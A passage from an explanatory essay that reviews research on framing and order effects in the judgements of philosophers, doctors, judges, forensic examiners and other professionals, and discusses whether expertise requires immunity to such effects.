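The 2015 results largely answer this objection. Philosophers who knew the cases shifted at least as much as those who did not, the enforced delay did not affect the shift, and people who reported settled opinions shifted no less than the rest. Some of those opinions may still have been less settled than participants believed. Participants reported whether their opinions were settled at the end of the survey, after judging the cases, and Rini notes that people may misremember a new answer as their old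 one. Still, philosophers who make that mistake should worry a defender of philosophers' expertise. Rini recommends testing the same philosophers twice, some time apart, and asking how confident they are. None of the experiments on professional philosophers did this.

The evidence is mixed on whether philosophers use their intuitions better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the doctrine of double effect, roughly that killing one person as a means of saving others is morally worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen the lever case first, and 46 per cent if they had seen it second. Rini describes a bigger gap, from about two-thirds to less than one-third, when the order of the moral luck cases changed as well. All of these philosophers had judged the same cases before answering. They seemed to be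 fitting their principles to judgements that the order had distorted, which people without philosophical training did not do.

Rini infers from such gaps that the order affected only a minority of philosophers, 42 per cent overall and 34 per cent of ethicists, and that the rest gave their familiar answers. But the gaps give only the minimum share whose answers changed with the order, so the true share could be larger, or even a majority.

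The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62 per cent after the other. Kauppinen takes this as a sign that philosophers do not simply base their principles on their latest judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are more cautious, because only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of 2012. They also found that support for a different principle did shift. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent thought it morally better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about pushing.

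### Five biases in expert ethicists

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers' moral intuitions differed from students' but were no steadier. They examined the actor-observer effect, in which people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else doing it. In one case, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to execute twenty villagers, and the captain offers to free the rest if a visiting traveller will shoot one. Of the philosophers surveyed at a conference, 36 per cent thought the traveller was morally obliged to shoot when the traveller was "you", but only 9 per cent when he was "Jim". Students showed the opposite pattern, at 19 and 53 per cent. In a trolley case, 89 per cent of philosophers thought "you" could permissibly throw the switch, against 64 per cent for "John", which again reversed an earlier result with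 students.

These experiments were small, with 62 and 49 philosophers, and Demaree-Cotton's doubt about exchanging "Jim" for "you" applies to both. Tobia and colleagues concede that they surveyed philosophers of all kinds, so their results don't show whether ethicists would do better. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), tested a large sample of ethicists and lay people and found no significant actor-observer effect in either group. They suspect that the effect does not exist, and another team has also failed to replicate it. A related report that a clean smell swayed philosophers' moral judgements deserves similar caution, because social priming findings have often failed to replicate.

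Horvath and Wiegmann studied five biases, including the actor-observer effect. Each participant read five cases, one for each bias, and rated how much they agreed with a moral claim about each. The researchers randomly assigned people either to versions expected to raise agreement or to versions expected to lower it. In one case, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the claim ended by saying that the fisherman would be killed.

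Across the five cases, the manipulation affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The results for single cases varied:

- The shark wording had a significant effect on lay people but not on ethicists.
- The disease-type problem produced the biggest effect of all. It moved both groups, but ethicists less.
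- On a looser statistical test, ethicists also responded to an irrelevant extra option and to mental accounting, which means treating equal gains or losses differently according to how one groups them.

The ethicists did slightly better on two cases out of five. A reader of the study objected that lay people may have taken the word "killed" as a hint about Carl's intentions, which could be morally relevant. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests such an intention, and that if lay people read one into it, the ethicists still understood the case better. However, when Schwitzgebel asked about the shark result, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would lose its statistical significance after a correction for testing several biases at once.

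The ethicists' advantage on the disease-type problem would remain after that correction, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no such advantage in a large sample of philosophers. The choice of comparison group might explain the disagreement. Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with lay people, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics, so the ethicists' advantage may have come from a long education of any kind. Horvath and Wiegmann see only "cold comfort" for the defence in their results, since nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases ethicists will resist.

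### Judging cases in the middle of an argument

Kauppinen accepts that these findings give some reason to worry, but doubts that they reveal much about philosophy as philosophers practise it. When Thomson presents the lever case in a paper, readers know that she is testing the idea that doing harm is always impermissible while allowing it is not, know which theories disagree about the case, and have similar cases in mind. A survey provides none of this context, and nothing depends on the answer. Kauppinen admits that he is tempted to finish such questionnaires as fast as possible.

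The reflection instructions do not resolve this objection, because thinking about an isolated case for a minute or two is very different from working through a theory. But testing philosophers during a theoretical debate would create another problem, which Rini raised with Kauppinen. Philosophers absorbed in an argument are also the most likely to judge a case as their own theory requires.

According to Kauppinen's explanation of order effects, philosophers can correct for them. Trolley cases set a reason to save more people against a reason not to harm anyone, and whichever case comes first makes one of these reasons more noticeable. Readers who first consider pushing the stranger have the harm in mind, so they judge pulling the lever more severely. Those who start with the lever case are more aware of the number of lives saved, but their opposition to pushing the stranger is too firm for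 this to change their judgement. Philosophers can protect themselves by comparing many cases side by side, as Thomson and Frances Kamm do.

One experiment that Kauppinen describes does not fit this explanation well. Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer gave professional ethicists a version of the stranger case with nine people on the track, together with a complicated case with six options. When the stranger case came first, 32 per cent found pushing acceptable, compared with 55 per cent when it came after the six-option case. Kauppinen replies that nobody can judge six options at once by intuition. That is plausible, but it does not explain why order affected the ethicists' judgements of the simpler case, where the intuition is supposed to be firm.

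Kauppinen also points to how philosophers treat their intuitions once they have them. Jeff McMahan, for instance, puts little weight on his own example of killing a careful driver in self-defence, because most people have only weak intuitions about it. An experiment on lay people, published by Jennifer Wright in 2010, gives this practice some support, because order had less effect on judgements that people made with confidence. But in the 2015 study, philosophers who claimed settled opinions were not noticeably steadier than the others.

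Criticism from colleagues is another safeguard. If a philosopher's verdict depends on an irrelevant detail, somebody will probably notice and ask why the detail matters. This should catch individual mistakes better than mistakes that most of the profession shares. Kauppinen thinks it highly unlikely that most philosophers accept pulling the lever because they met that case first. But Philippa Foot published the original trolley case in 1967 and Thomson added the footbridge in 1976, so a teacher who follows the problem's history will present them in that order.

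Researchers could test some of these safeguards by giving groups of philosophers the same argument with its cases in different orders, letting them discuss it at length, and comparing their conclusions. Kauppinen is not convinced that expertise with cases can be tested except by judging other people's judgements oneself, or perhaps by peer review. If that is right, the defence would rest on the opinion of people whose judgement is in question.

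### One skill, many skills or learned answers

Egler and Ross argue that philosophical skill is a collection of narrower skills, each of which only some philosophers have and each of which protects against only some mistakes. Much of this debate instead assumes that philosophers either have the relevant expertise or lack it. Judgements about what another person knows seem to come from the everyday ability to work out what others are thinking, which goes wrong when people project their own knowledge onto someone less informed. The feeling that nobody may sacrifice one person to save five seems to come largely from emotion, so practice that corrects the first kind of judgement need not improve the second. Horvath and Wiegmann's uneven results are consistent with Egler and Ross's view but too weak to confirm it.

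Researchers at the University of Warsaw looked for such skills in students. They asked 226 undergraduates in philosophy and, for comparison, cognitive science about the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over three and a half years. A general skill at judging cases should have changed the philosophy students' answers in many areas, while a skill specific to one area, such as the theory of knowledge, should have changed their answers to most cases in that area.

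The researchers found neither pattern. Philosophy students changed their minds sharply about Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck, as when they read the correct time from a stopped clock. On a scale from −5 to 5 that combined each student's answer with their confidence in it, the average fell by about 1.6 points over the first semester, when their epistemology course covered these cases. Their answers also changed on another case the course covered, about a real barn in a landscape full of fake ones. The course did not cover a third case, in which a man has accurate beliefs about the temperature because of a device in his brain, and the students showed no clear move towards the accepted answer on it.

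The researchers suggest that the students had mostly adopted the accepted answers to particular cases, without acquiring a skill they could apply to new ones. They found no evidence that students with unorthodox answers were more likely to drop out. But they did not test whether wording or order influenced the students less as their training went on, and professional philosophers have many more years of practice. Their results count mainly against the assumption that philosophical training improves judgement about cases in general.

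Jesper Ryberg has questioned whether we can assume that philosophers' intuitions are better than novices', as we do with experts in other fields. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies that philosophers receive enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions, and that experience in philosophy plausibly affects those intuitions. The Warsaw study supports Andow on the second point, since a single course changed students' answers considerably. But the students were learning which answers philosophers accept, and nobody could check those answers against an independent record of the truth. If the order of cases had distorted their teachers' judgement, the students would have learned the distortion too.

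Philosophers may be able to help people with moral decisions even if their own intuitions are no better than other people's. In Mintz-Woo's *How moral philosophers can help society* (2025), they do this by helping people make more informed choices, though people may still disagree about how to weigh each theory's benefits and drawbacks. This role relies less on philosophers' intuitions, but they still have to choose the order and wording of the options.

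## Framing and order effects in doctors, judges and other professionals

Experiments give little support to the idea that experience protects doctors, judges and other professionals from framing and order effects better than it protects philosophers. It might do so because doctors often learn how their patients fared and appeal courts can overturn a judge's ruling, while philosophers seldom find out whether they judged an imaginary case correctly. Judges have sometimes resisted framing slightly better than lay people, but intelligence agents have done worse than students.

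### Doctors choosing treatments and making diagnoses

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, 1982) reports the best-known medical experiment. The researchers asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years but a higher risk of dying immediately. Some participants received the figures as chances of living and others as chances of dying.

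All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described survival. Kahneman later reported in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that 84 per cent of the physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month after it, compared with 50 per cent when they read that 10 per cent die in that month.

McNeil and colleagues also found that respondents chose surgery more often when told the treatments' names, and when given life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to particular dates. These two shifts are weaker evidence of distortion, because both changes gave respondents more information. A physician who knows that one treatment is surgery, for example, can draw on knowledge of surgery that the figures leave out.

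The physicians were answering as imaginary patients, so the experiment doesn't show that framing would have changed their advice to real patients. There is also no correct choice between the treatments, since a person may reasonably care more about the next few months or about the years after them.

Diagnosis is different, because the patient either has the disease or does not. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent 400 randomly chosen family physicians a short written case about a young woman with painful urination and asked how likely she was to have a urinary tract infection. They received 315 usable replies. One group read her history and physical examination results first, and the other group read them last. The average estimate was 50.9 per cent in the first group and 59.1 per cent in the second.

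Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio measures how much more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so both groups should have ended with the same odds. Instead, the odds were about 1.04 to 1 in the first group and 1.44 to 1 in the second. *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* derives likelihood ratios from the physicians' estimates, and these show that the difference arose because physicians gave the history and examination more weight when they read them last.

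*Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, an earlier experiment by Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, found a similar result. Family physicians who read a patient's past medical history at the start of the case thought it much less significant than those who read it at the end, and the two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis. Both experiments show that medical training doesn't eliminate the order effect, but neither had a lay comparison group, so they can't show whether training reduces it.

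### Judges deciding hypothetical cases

The first large test of framing in judges suggested that they have a modest advantage. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States a copyright dispute over $200,000. If the case went to trial, the plaintiff would have an even chance of winning and each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees. Half the judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept a $60,000 settlement, and the other half considered whether the defendant should agree to pay $140,000.

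On average, the plaintiff could expect ½ × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 from a trial, and the defendant could expect to lose ½ × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000. Each settlement offer was $10,000 better than the average outcome of a trial. Yet 40 per cent of judges favoured settling when they advised the plaintiff, who stood to gain, and only 25 per cent when they advised the defendant, who stood to lose. Other people had shown larger gaps on similar problems.

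However, the two versions of this problem differ in more than wording, because they are about different parties. The defendant's possible outcomes are all $200,000 worse than the plaintiff's, and a judge might think that one party can better afford to take a risk.

In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) followed this up with eight experiments on a total of 1,186 judges, nearly all from the United States. They recruited the judges at conferences and randomly gave each of them one version of a case. In six of the experiments, the judges chose between two answers.

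| Case | Decision measured | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | The company was right to choose the certain option | 91% | 74% |
| Bankruptcy | Approve the plan with a certain payment | 92% | 73% |
| Consultant's pay | The new pay is unfair | 0% | 45% |
| Mistaken sale | Cancel the sale | 41% | 82% |
| Age discrimination | Find for the plaintiff | 14% | 30% |
| Water rights | Uphold the agency's decision to cancel them | 87% | 76% |

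Only the vaccine and bankruptcy cases describe the same facts in different words, and both are adaptations of the disease problem. In the vaccine case, where a drug company has chosen the certain option over the gamble, the wording shifted judges' answers by 17 percentage points, which is consistent with a flip rate anywhere from 17 to 35 per cent. The shift among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 50 points, which is unusually large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems that found an average gap of 22 points. Judges look close to typical by that standard, although no lay people answered the same two cases.

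In the other four experiments, the facts changed as well. The consultant either took a 7 per cent pay cut when prices were stable or received a 5 per cent rise when inflation was 12 per cent. Both reduce what the pay will buy by roughly the same amount, but cutting someone's pay is a different act from failing to keep up with inflation. In the mistaken sale, either a seller has let a video game worth $38,000 go for $1, or a buyer has paid $38,000 for a game worth $1. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that judges may have suspected the seller who received $38,000 of misrepresentation. They reply that such explanations differ from case to case, whereas a greater concern for losses explains all eight results. That is a good argument that losses weigh heavily with judges, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong. The law itself sometimes treats losses differently. For example, it excuses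 people from contracts that have become impracticable, but not from contracts that have become less profitable than a new offer.

One of the remaining experiments comes closer to having a right answer. A contractor abandons a flooring job, which costs the plaintiff a $20,000 bonus but saves the plaintiff the $12,000 price of the floor. Damages should leave the plaintiff as well off as if the floor had been finished, so they should be $8,000 plus something for harm to the plaintiff's reputation. The contractor's reason for leaving is irrelevant to this sum, but judges awarded an average of $8,000 when the contractor left to avoid losing $1,000 and $10,400 when the contractor left to earn an extra $1,000. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

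In experiments reported in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, trial judges also imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the numerical judgements of 563 judges. This is anchoring, a separate effect in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards itself.

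Judges usually hear from both sides, but Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that this reliably cancels out framing, because in about a third of cases at least one party has no lawyer to describe the case in terms that suit that party. Seeing both descriptions also doesn't always remove the effect. In a 1998 experiment that they cite, 31 per cent of people who saw both versions of the disease problem still chose differently in each.

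### Parole hearings and the judge's last break

One of the best-known order effects in professional judgement comes from real parole rulings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covered more than 1,000 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings was about 65 per cent at the start of each session and fell gradually to nearly zero by the end.

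Nobody assigned the prisoners to their places in the queue at random, so the order may not have caused this fall. If it did, the distortion would be enormous. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer with them shortly after a break. If having a lawyer improved a prisoner's chances, judges who treated every case alike would still grant parole more often at the start of a session.

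Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a second problem, which is that judges may plan their cases around breaks. If a refusal takes five minutes and a grant of parole takes ten, a judge with seven minutes left before lunch might hear a case that looks like a refusal but postpone one that looks more promising. The last case before lunch would then always be a refusal, even if hunger and tiredness had not altered any ruling. Glöckner's simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect, though a smaller one remains possible.

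Two of the original researchers have since studied the question again with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed rulings from the same setting between 2005 and 2008 and found a similar but weaker pattern. The pattern remained when prisoners with lawyers and prisoners without them were analysed separately. Eleven other characteristics of the prisoners and their cases were balanced across positions in the queue. The paper also tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation and found little support for it. These checks answer the objection about lawyers fairly well, but no team without a stake in the original result has confirmed them yet.

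Meier and colleagues also examined whether the prisoners later returned to prison. If prisoners early and late in a session are otherwise alike, a difference in how many return must come from the difference in how many received parole. On this assumption, raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point reduced the chance of returning to prison by 2013 by 0.6 points, so the late refusals would have harmed the public as well as the prisoners. However, the estimate implies that parole would keep about 60 of every 100 affected prisoners from returning, which is surprisingly high when only 42 per cent of all the prisoners in the data returned. If lower-risk prisoners tended to appear earlier for a reason not recorded in the data, they would have received parole more often and returned less often even if parole itself had no effect.

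### Intelligence agents and the gist of a problem

*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest case of professionals doing worse than novices. Intelligence agents, college students and adults who had left college made 30 choices between options with different risks, each of which had a gain version and a loss version. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were also more confident in their decisions.

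Reyna had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store a problem both verbatim, with its exact words and numbers, and as a gist, the basic meaning of the options. In the "saved" version of the disease problem, the gist is a choice between saving some people and either saving some or saving nobody, so the certain option looks better. In the "die" version, it is a choice between some people dying and either some dying or nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. The numbers play almost no part in this reasoning. Framing effects grow when experimenters delete the numbers, which is hard to explain with prospect theory because it derives choices from the size of the outcomes.

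People rely more on gist as they grow up, and according to Reyna and colleagues, professional experience increases that reliance. Relying on gist usually helps experienced people recognise what matters without working through every detail, but it fails when two descriptions of the same numbers have different gists. Reyna and colleagues tested this explanation by presenting the problems to students in a way that should encourage them to rely on gist. The students then looked as biased as the agents.

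The account explains the agents' results well, but it is less certain that experience caused them. People choose to apply for intelligence work and agencies select among them, so the agents may have differed from the students before their careers began. If experience generally strengthened framing effects, the more experienced judges should also have shifted more, but Rachlinski and Wistrich found no significant difference by experience in their cases on water rights and medical negligence. Those cases did not involve a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, though, so they are not a close test of Reyna's theory. The agents' task was also narrower than their job, much of which is assessing uncertain evidence.

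The gist account suggests the simple precaution of stating both halves of every outcome. Kühberger describes an experiment by James Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option was that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die".

### Forensic examiners and what they should know about a case

Many forensic questions have a definite answer. Two fingerprints, for example, either come from the same finger or do not. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged a match in casework about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked them to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three examiners said that the prints did not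 match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

Few experiments on experts come as close to their real work as this one, but five people is a very small sample. Examiners also sometimes change their conclusions without being told a misleading story. Dror and Charlton tested six examiners on several pairs each. Most conclusions stayed the same, but some changed even when the examiners had no new information about the case.

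The story about the FBI, which influenced examiners through neither wording nor order, is an example of what forensic scientists call contextual information. They disagree about how much of this information is irrelevant. Suppose a suspect has confessed. The confession is relevant because it makes it more likely that the suspect's fingerprints are at the scene, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. But the court will hear about the confession separately. If it has also influenced the examiner, the court will count it twice, believing that the two pieces of evidence are independent. For this reason, the US National Commission on Forensic Science recommended in 2015 that examiners use only the information they need to draw conclusions from the physical evidence by an accepted method.

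That rule is harder to apply to forensic pathologists, who have to decide whether a death was an accident or a homicide. In a study published in 2021, Dror and colleagues gave 133 of them the same medical findings about a dead child. In one version the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the other the child was white and had been with a grandmother. Pathologists who read the first version were more likely to rule the death a homicide. Other pathologists objected, reasonably, that the carer's identity is evidence they should consider. Because race and carer changed together, the experiment could not show which had influenced the rulings.

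### Professionals and other people in pooled studies

Meta-analyses offer a broader comparison, at least for framing. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 200 effects from about 30,000 participants. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, with no significant difference between participant groups. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framing Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) covered 51 later studies and found an average effect of 0.44 for risky choices. A 2018 update of Kühberger's analysis corrected for publication bias and put the effect at 0.52. In a 2023 review of this literature, Kühberger found no consistent relationship between experience and susceptibility to framing.

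These averages make it unlikely that professionals in general resist framing much better than other people, but they are less useful for detecting a small difference in either direction. Researchers often give professionals a problem from their own field and give students the disease problem, so comparisons across studies mix the effect of the profession with the effect of the task. Reyna and colleagues avoided this by giving all three groups the same problems, but theirs is only one study. The task clearly matters a great deal, since average effects in the 2018 analysis ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 standard deviations depending on how researchers set up the problem.

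### From written cases to real decisions

Most of these professionals read a few paragraphs about an invented case. At work they have full files, colleagues and more time, which might weaken the effects. But they may also be tired or hurried, and time pressure tends to make framing effects larger. There is little direct evidence from the workplace. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review of research on emergency care outside hospitals, found three studies that mention framing. In one, examples of framing came up in five of ten interviews. Such interviews can show that clinicians encounter framing, but not how often it changes what they do.

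Wording may also carry more information at work than in an experiment. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that rational people need not always respond the same way to logically equivalent statements. A surgeon who tells a colleague that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, may be hinting that the colleague should recommend it, and the colleague could sensibly take the hint. An experimenter who picks the wording at random removes that information, so the habit of reading hints into wording, which misleads people in the experiment, might help them on the ward.

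It is also hard to tell how much harm the shifts do. For the choice between surgery and radiation, or between two bankruptcy plans of equal average value, nobody can say which wording led to the worse decision. The diagnosis experiment allows a rough calculation of the error. The two groups' average estimates were 8.2 points apart, so whatever the correct probability was, they must have been off by at least 4.1 points on average. But an error of that size affects a patient only if it moves the doctor's estimate across the threshold for prescribing treatment.

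Professional golf is one of the few fields where researchers can directly measure how much framing harms performance. Every stroke adds one to a golfer's total, whether it is for par (the expected score on a hole) or birdie (one stroke better). Yet Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer found in 2011 that professionals make par putts more often than comparable birdie putts, apparently because falling short of par feels like a loss. The effect persisted even though these players see the result of every putt within seconds and have a great deal of money at stake.

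## Whether expertise requires immunity

Being immune to a distorting factor means that it never changes one's judgement. Wording, order or both affect the judgements of philosophers, doctors and judges, so if expertise required immunity, these professions would contain very few experts. None of the main accounts of expertise requires it. But some don't require accuracy either, and even a very accurate expert may not be accurate enough for some purposes.

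### What makes someone an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines experts in a field as those who have more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, which excludes someone who merely avoids a few popular mistakes in a subject where nearly everyone is misinformed. Finally, they need the skill to use what they know to answer new questions correctly.

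Framing mainly threatens an expert's skill at answering new questions. The wording of a question might change a physician's estimate for a new patient, but it hardly affects their knowledge of anatomy. Goldman's account does not require experts to be immune to framing, because someone whose estimates sometimes shift can still know far more than most people and answer new questions better.

Oliver Scholz's objection to Goldman's account, reported by Seidel (2014) in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, makes immunity look even less suitable as a requirement. Lay people have few beliefs about a technical subject and therefore few false ones, Scholz argues, while a specialist has many sophisticated beliefs and a higher risk of error. A standard that counted every mistake against the specialist would favour people who have no opinions on the subject.

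Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", which covers anyone who thoroughly knows a field's evidence and rival views, even if they are largely wrong on its main questions. A philosopher who has read everything on the trolley problem is an expert in this sense, even if the order of the cases strongly affects their verdicts. They can explain the arguments well, but their knowledge of the debate is not by itself a reason to adopt their verdicts.

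Psychologists more often define expertise by performance. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines it as knowledge of a particular field, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance". Larrick and Feiler include "reproducible" to rule out luck, since anyone can do well on a few cases. Experts must therefore perform well repeatedly, but they can do so even if some of their answers depend on wording. A doctor who diagnosed well only when the medical history came last in the file would not meet this definition, because the doctor's performance would drop whenever the order changed.

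Performance in an experiment can also misrepresent experts' abilities. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, treats performance as a sign of underlying knowledge and skill, and warns that experimenters often set tasks outside the expert's field or ask for answers in an unfamiliar form. Bolger cites a review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants that found many of the biases seen in experiments on students, but concluded that experience or a more familiar task reduced many of them.

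Other accounts make expertise depend at least partly on social recognition. *Expertise and Society* points out that people whom other experts consider incompetent may never receive a degree, publish in a journal or join a professional society. An expert whom lay people do not recognise may, like Cassandra, be right and still go unheard. On a purely social account, recognition is enough, so an expert need not be immune to framing or order effects, or even be right. Larrick and Feiler describe an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to events. An astrologer who worked only from dates of birth could even be completely immune to how clients word their questions.

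Some philosophers instead define experts by their ability to help lay people. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* objects that an expert may be unable to teach, while a largely incompetent person can pass on a few truths. Defining experts by their ability to help does not require them to be immune either, since an adviser can help people without being right every time.

### Two advisers

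A client might hold an expert to any of at least three standards for dealing with framing and order effects. The strictest is full immunity. A more moderate standard is that the effects influence the expert less than they influence lay people. A third is that the expert is right often enough despite them.

Suppose a client can consult either Anna or Ben on yes-or-no questions. Anna's answer changes with the wording in 10 per cent of cases, and she is right in all the others. If she meets each wording half the time, she is also right in half of the cases where her answer changes, so her accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95 per cent. Ben's answers never change with the wording, but he is right only 70 per cent of the time.

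| Requirement | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Fails | Passes |
| Less affected than lay people | Passes only if lay people flip on more than 10% of cases | Passes if lay people ever flip |
| Right at least 90% of the time | Passes | Fails |

Over 200 questions, Anna can expect to make 10 mistakes and Ben 60, yet a client who required full immunity would choose Ben. Anna would remain the better adviser even if an opponent worded every question to mislead her, because she would still be right 90 per cent of the time. The client can also find her doubtful answers by asking each question in both wordings and, when she contradicts herself, can look elsewhere if necessary. This check cannot distinguish Ben's mistakes from his correct answers, because his answers do not change with the wording.

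Ben's one advantage is that he treats like cases alike. This matters in court, where two defendants with the same facts should get the same verdict. Someone might reasonably give up a little accuracy for equal treatment, but 25 percentage points is a lot, and Ben's consistency doesn't help the people he judges wrongly.

The requirement to be less affected than lay people is odd because Anna can pass or fail it without changing at all. If lay people flip on 5 per cent of cases but are right only 60 per cent of the time, she fails, although her advice is far better than their own judgement. Comparing experts with lay people is useful for assessing the expertise defence, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are good evidence against that defence, but they do not show how often philosophers are right.

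Eyesight is reliable but not immune to illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length persistently look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, yet people rightly trust their eyes to judge most lengths. Seidel compares experts with perception. Perception strongly supports a belief under suitable conditions, such as when there is enough light and the observer is not short-sighted or on drugs. Trust in an expert also has conditions, such as the expert being honest, sober and under no threat.

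The comparison with visual illusions shows that a reliable source can have persistent distortions, but not that experts' distortions are equally harmless. Visual illusions are fairly rare, whereas every question has some wording and every series of cases comes in some order. Someone who doubts how two lines look can also measure them, but there is no comparable way to check whether it is wrong to turn the trolley.

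### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

Mizrahi's *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013) makes the most sweeping attack on trust in experts. Mizrahi's later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, restates it as follows.

1. An expert's judgement is evidence for a claim only if expert judgements are reliable.
2. Expert judgements are not reliable.
3. So an expert's judgement is not evidence for the claim.

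The argument concerns cases in which the truth is unknown and the only reason to believe a claim is that an expert says so. If the expert also supplies evidence, Mizrahi thinks the evidence supports the claim and the expert only relays that evidence.

In support of the first premise, Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time. Probably nobody would, but a source can be too weak to rely on and still provide some evidence. Suppose the odds on a yes-or-no question start out even, and sources are equally accurate whichever answer is true. A "yes" from a source that is right 55 per cent of the time then raises the odds of "yes" to 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to 1. A "yes" from Ben raises them to 2.3 to 1, and one from Anna to 19 to 1. Mizrahi accepts elsewhere in the paper that confidence in experts should rise with their accuracy, which fits these figures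 better than a sharp line between evidence and no evidence.

The second premise rests on studies of how experts perform. Mizrahi cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' predictions were only slightly better than chance, and a report that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals are rejected within a few years. Mizrahi also cites a figure that one diagnosis in 12 is wrong enough to risk significant harm to the patient. But this figure implies that 11 diagnoses in 12 avoid such a mistake, which is much better than doctors would do by guessing at random.

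Many of the other studies compare experts' answers with novices' answers, not with the correct ones. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, Mizrahi argues that experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance, because novices can only guess and a guesser is right half the time. But the "novices" in such studies are often trainees. Bolger describes a review of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, which found that training significantly improved accuracy and that further experience added almost nothing. The graduate students who matched experienced psychologists had already learned a good deal, so their equal performance doesn't suggest that either group was guessing.

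Seidel objects that the second premise generalises from an unrepresentative sample. Some of the studies concern predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than reports of established facts, and nearly all come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics. Low accuracy there does not establish low accuracy in physics, or even in a medical lecture. The objection succeeds against the claim that experts in general are unreliable. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, finds that the two philosophers partly misunderstand each other over the words "expert" and "opinion". The restriction to unknown truths is a likely source of confusion, because it does not specify, as Seidel points out, who must be ignorant of them. A student may not know whether a chemical reaction gives off heat, even though the professor does.

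Seidel also replies that, on a definition such as Goldman's, people who predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts are not experts. Seidel admits that this protects expertise from contrary evidence by definition, and Mizrahi rejects it for that reason. The definition also would not help a patient, who would still have to find out whether a particular doctor is accurate enough to count as an expert.

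Seidel also argues that a general distrust of experts undermines itself. One of Mizrahi's examples is the 1989 announcement that two chemists had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other scientists could not reproduce the result, but Mizrahi knows this only because they reported it. Mizrahi replies that the evidence comes from experiments, not opinions, and that trusting scientists to follow proper procedures is different from trusting their judgements. The distinction is fair, but a reader who did not witness an experiment still has to take the experimenters' word for what happened. The reply therefore allows someone to doubt experts' forecasts while accepting their reports of experiments, but not to doubt everything experts say.

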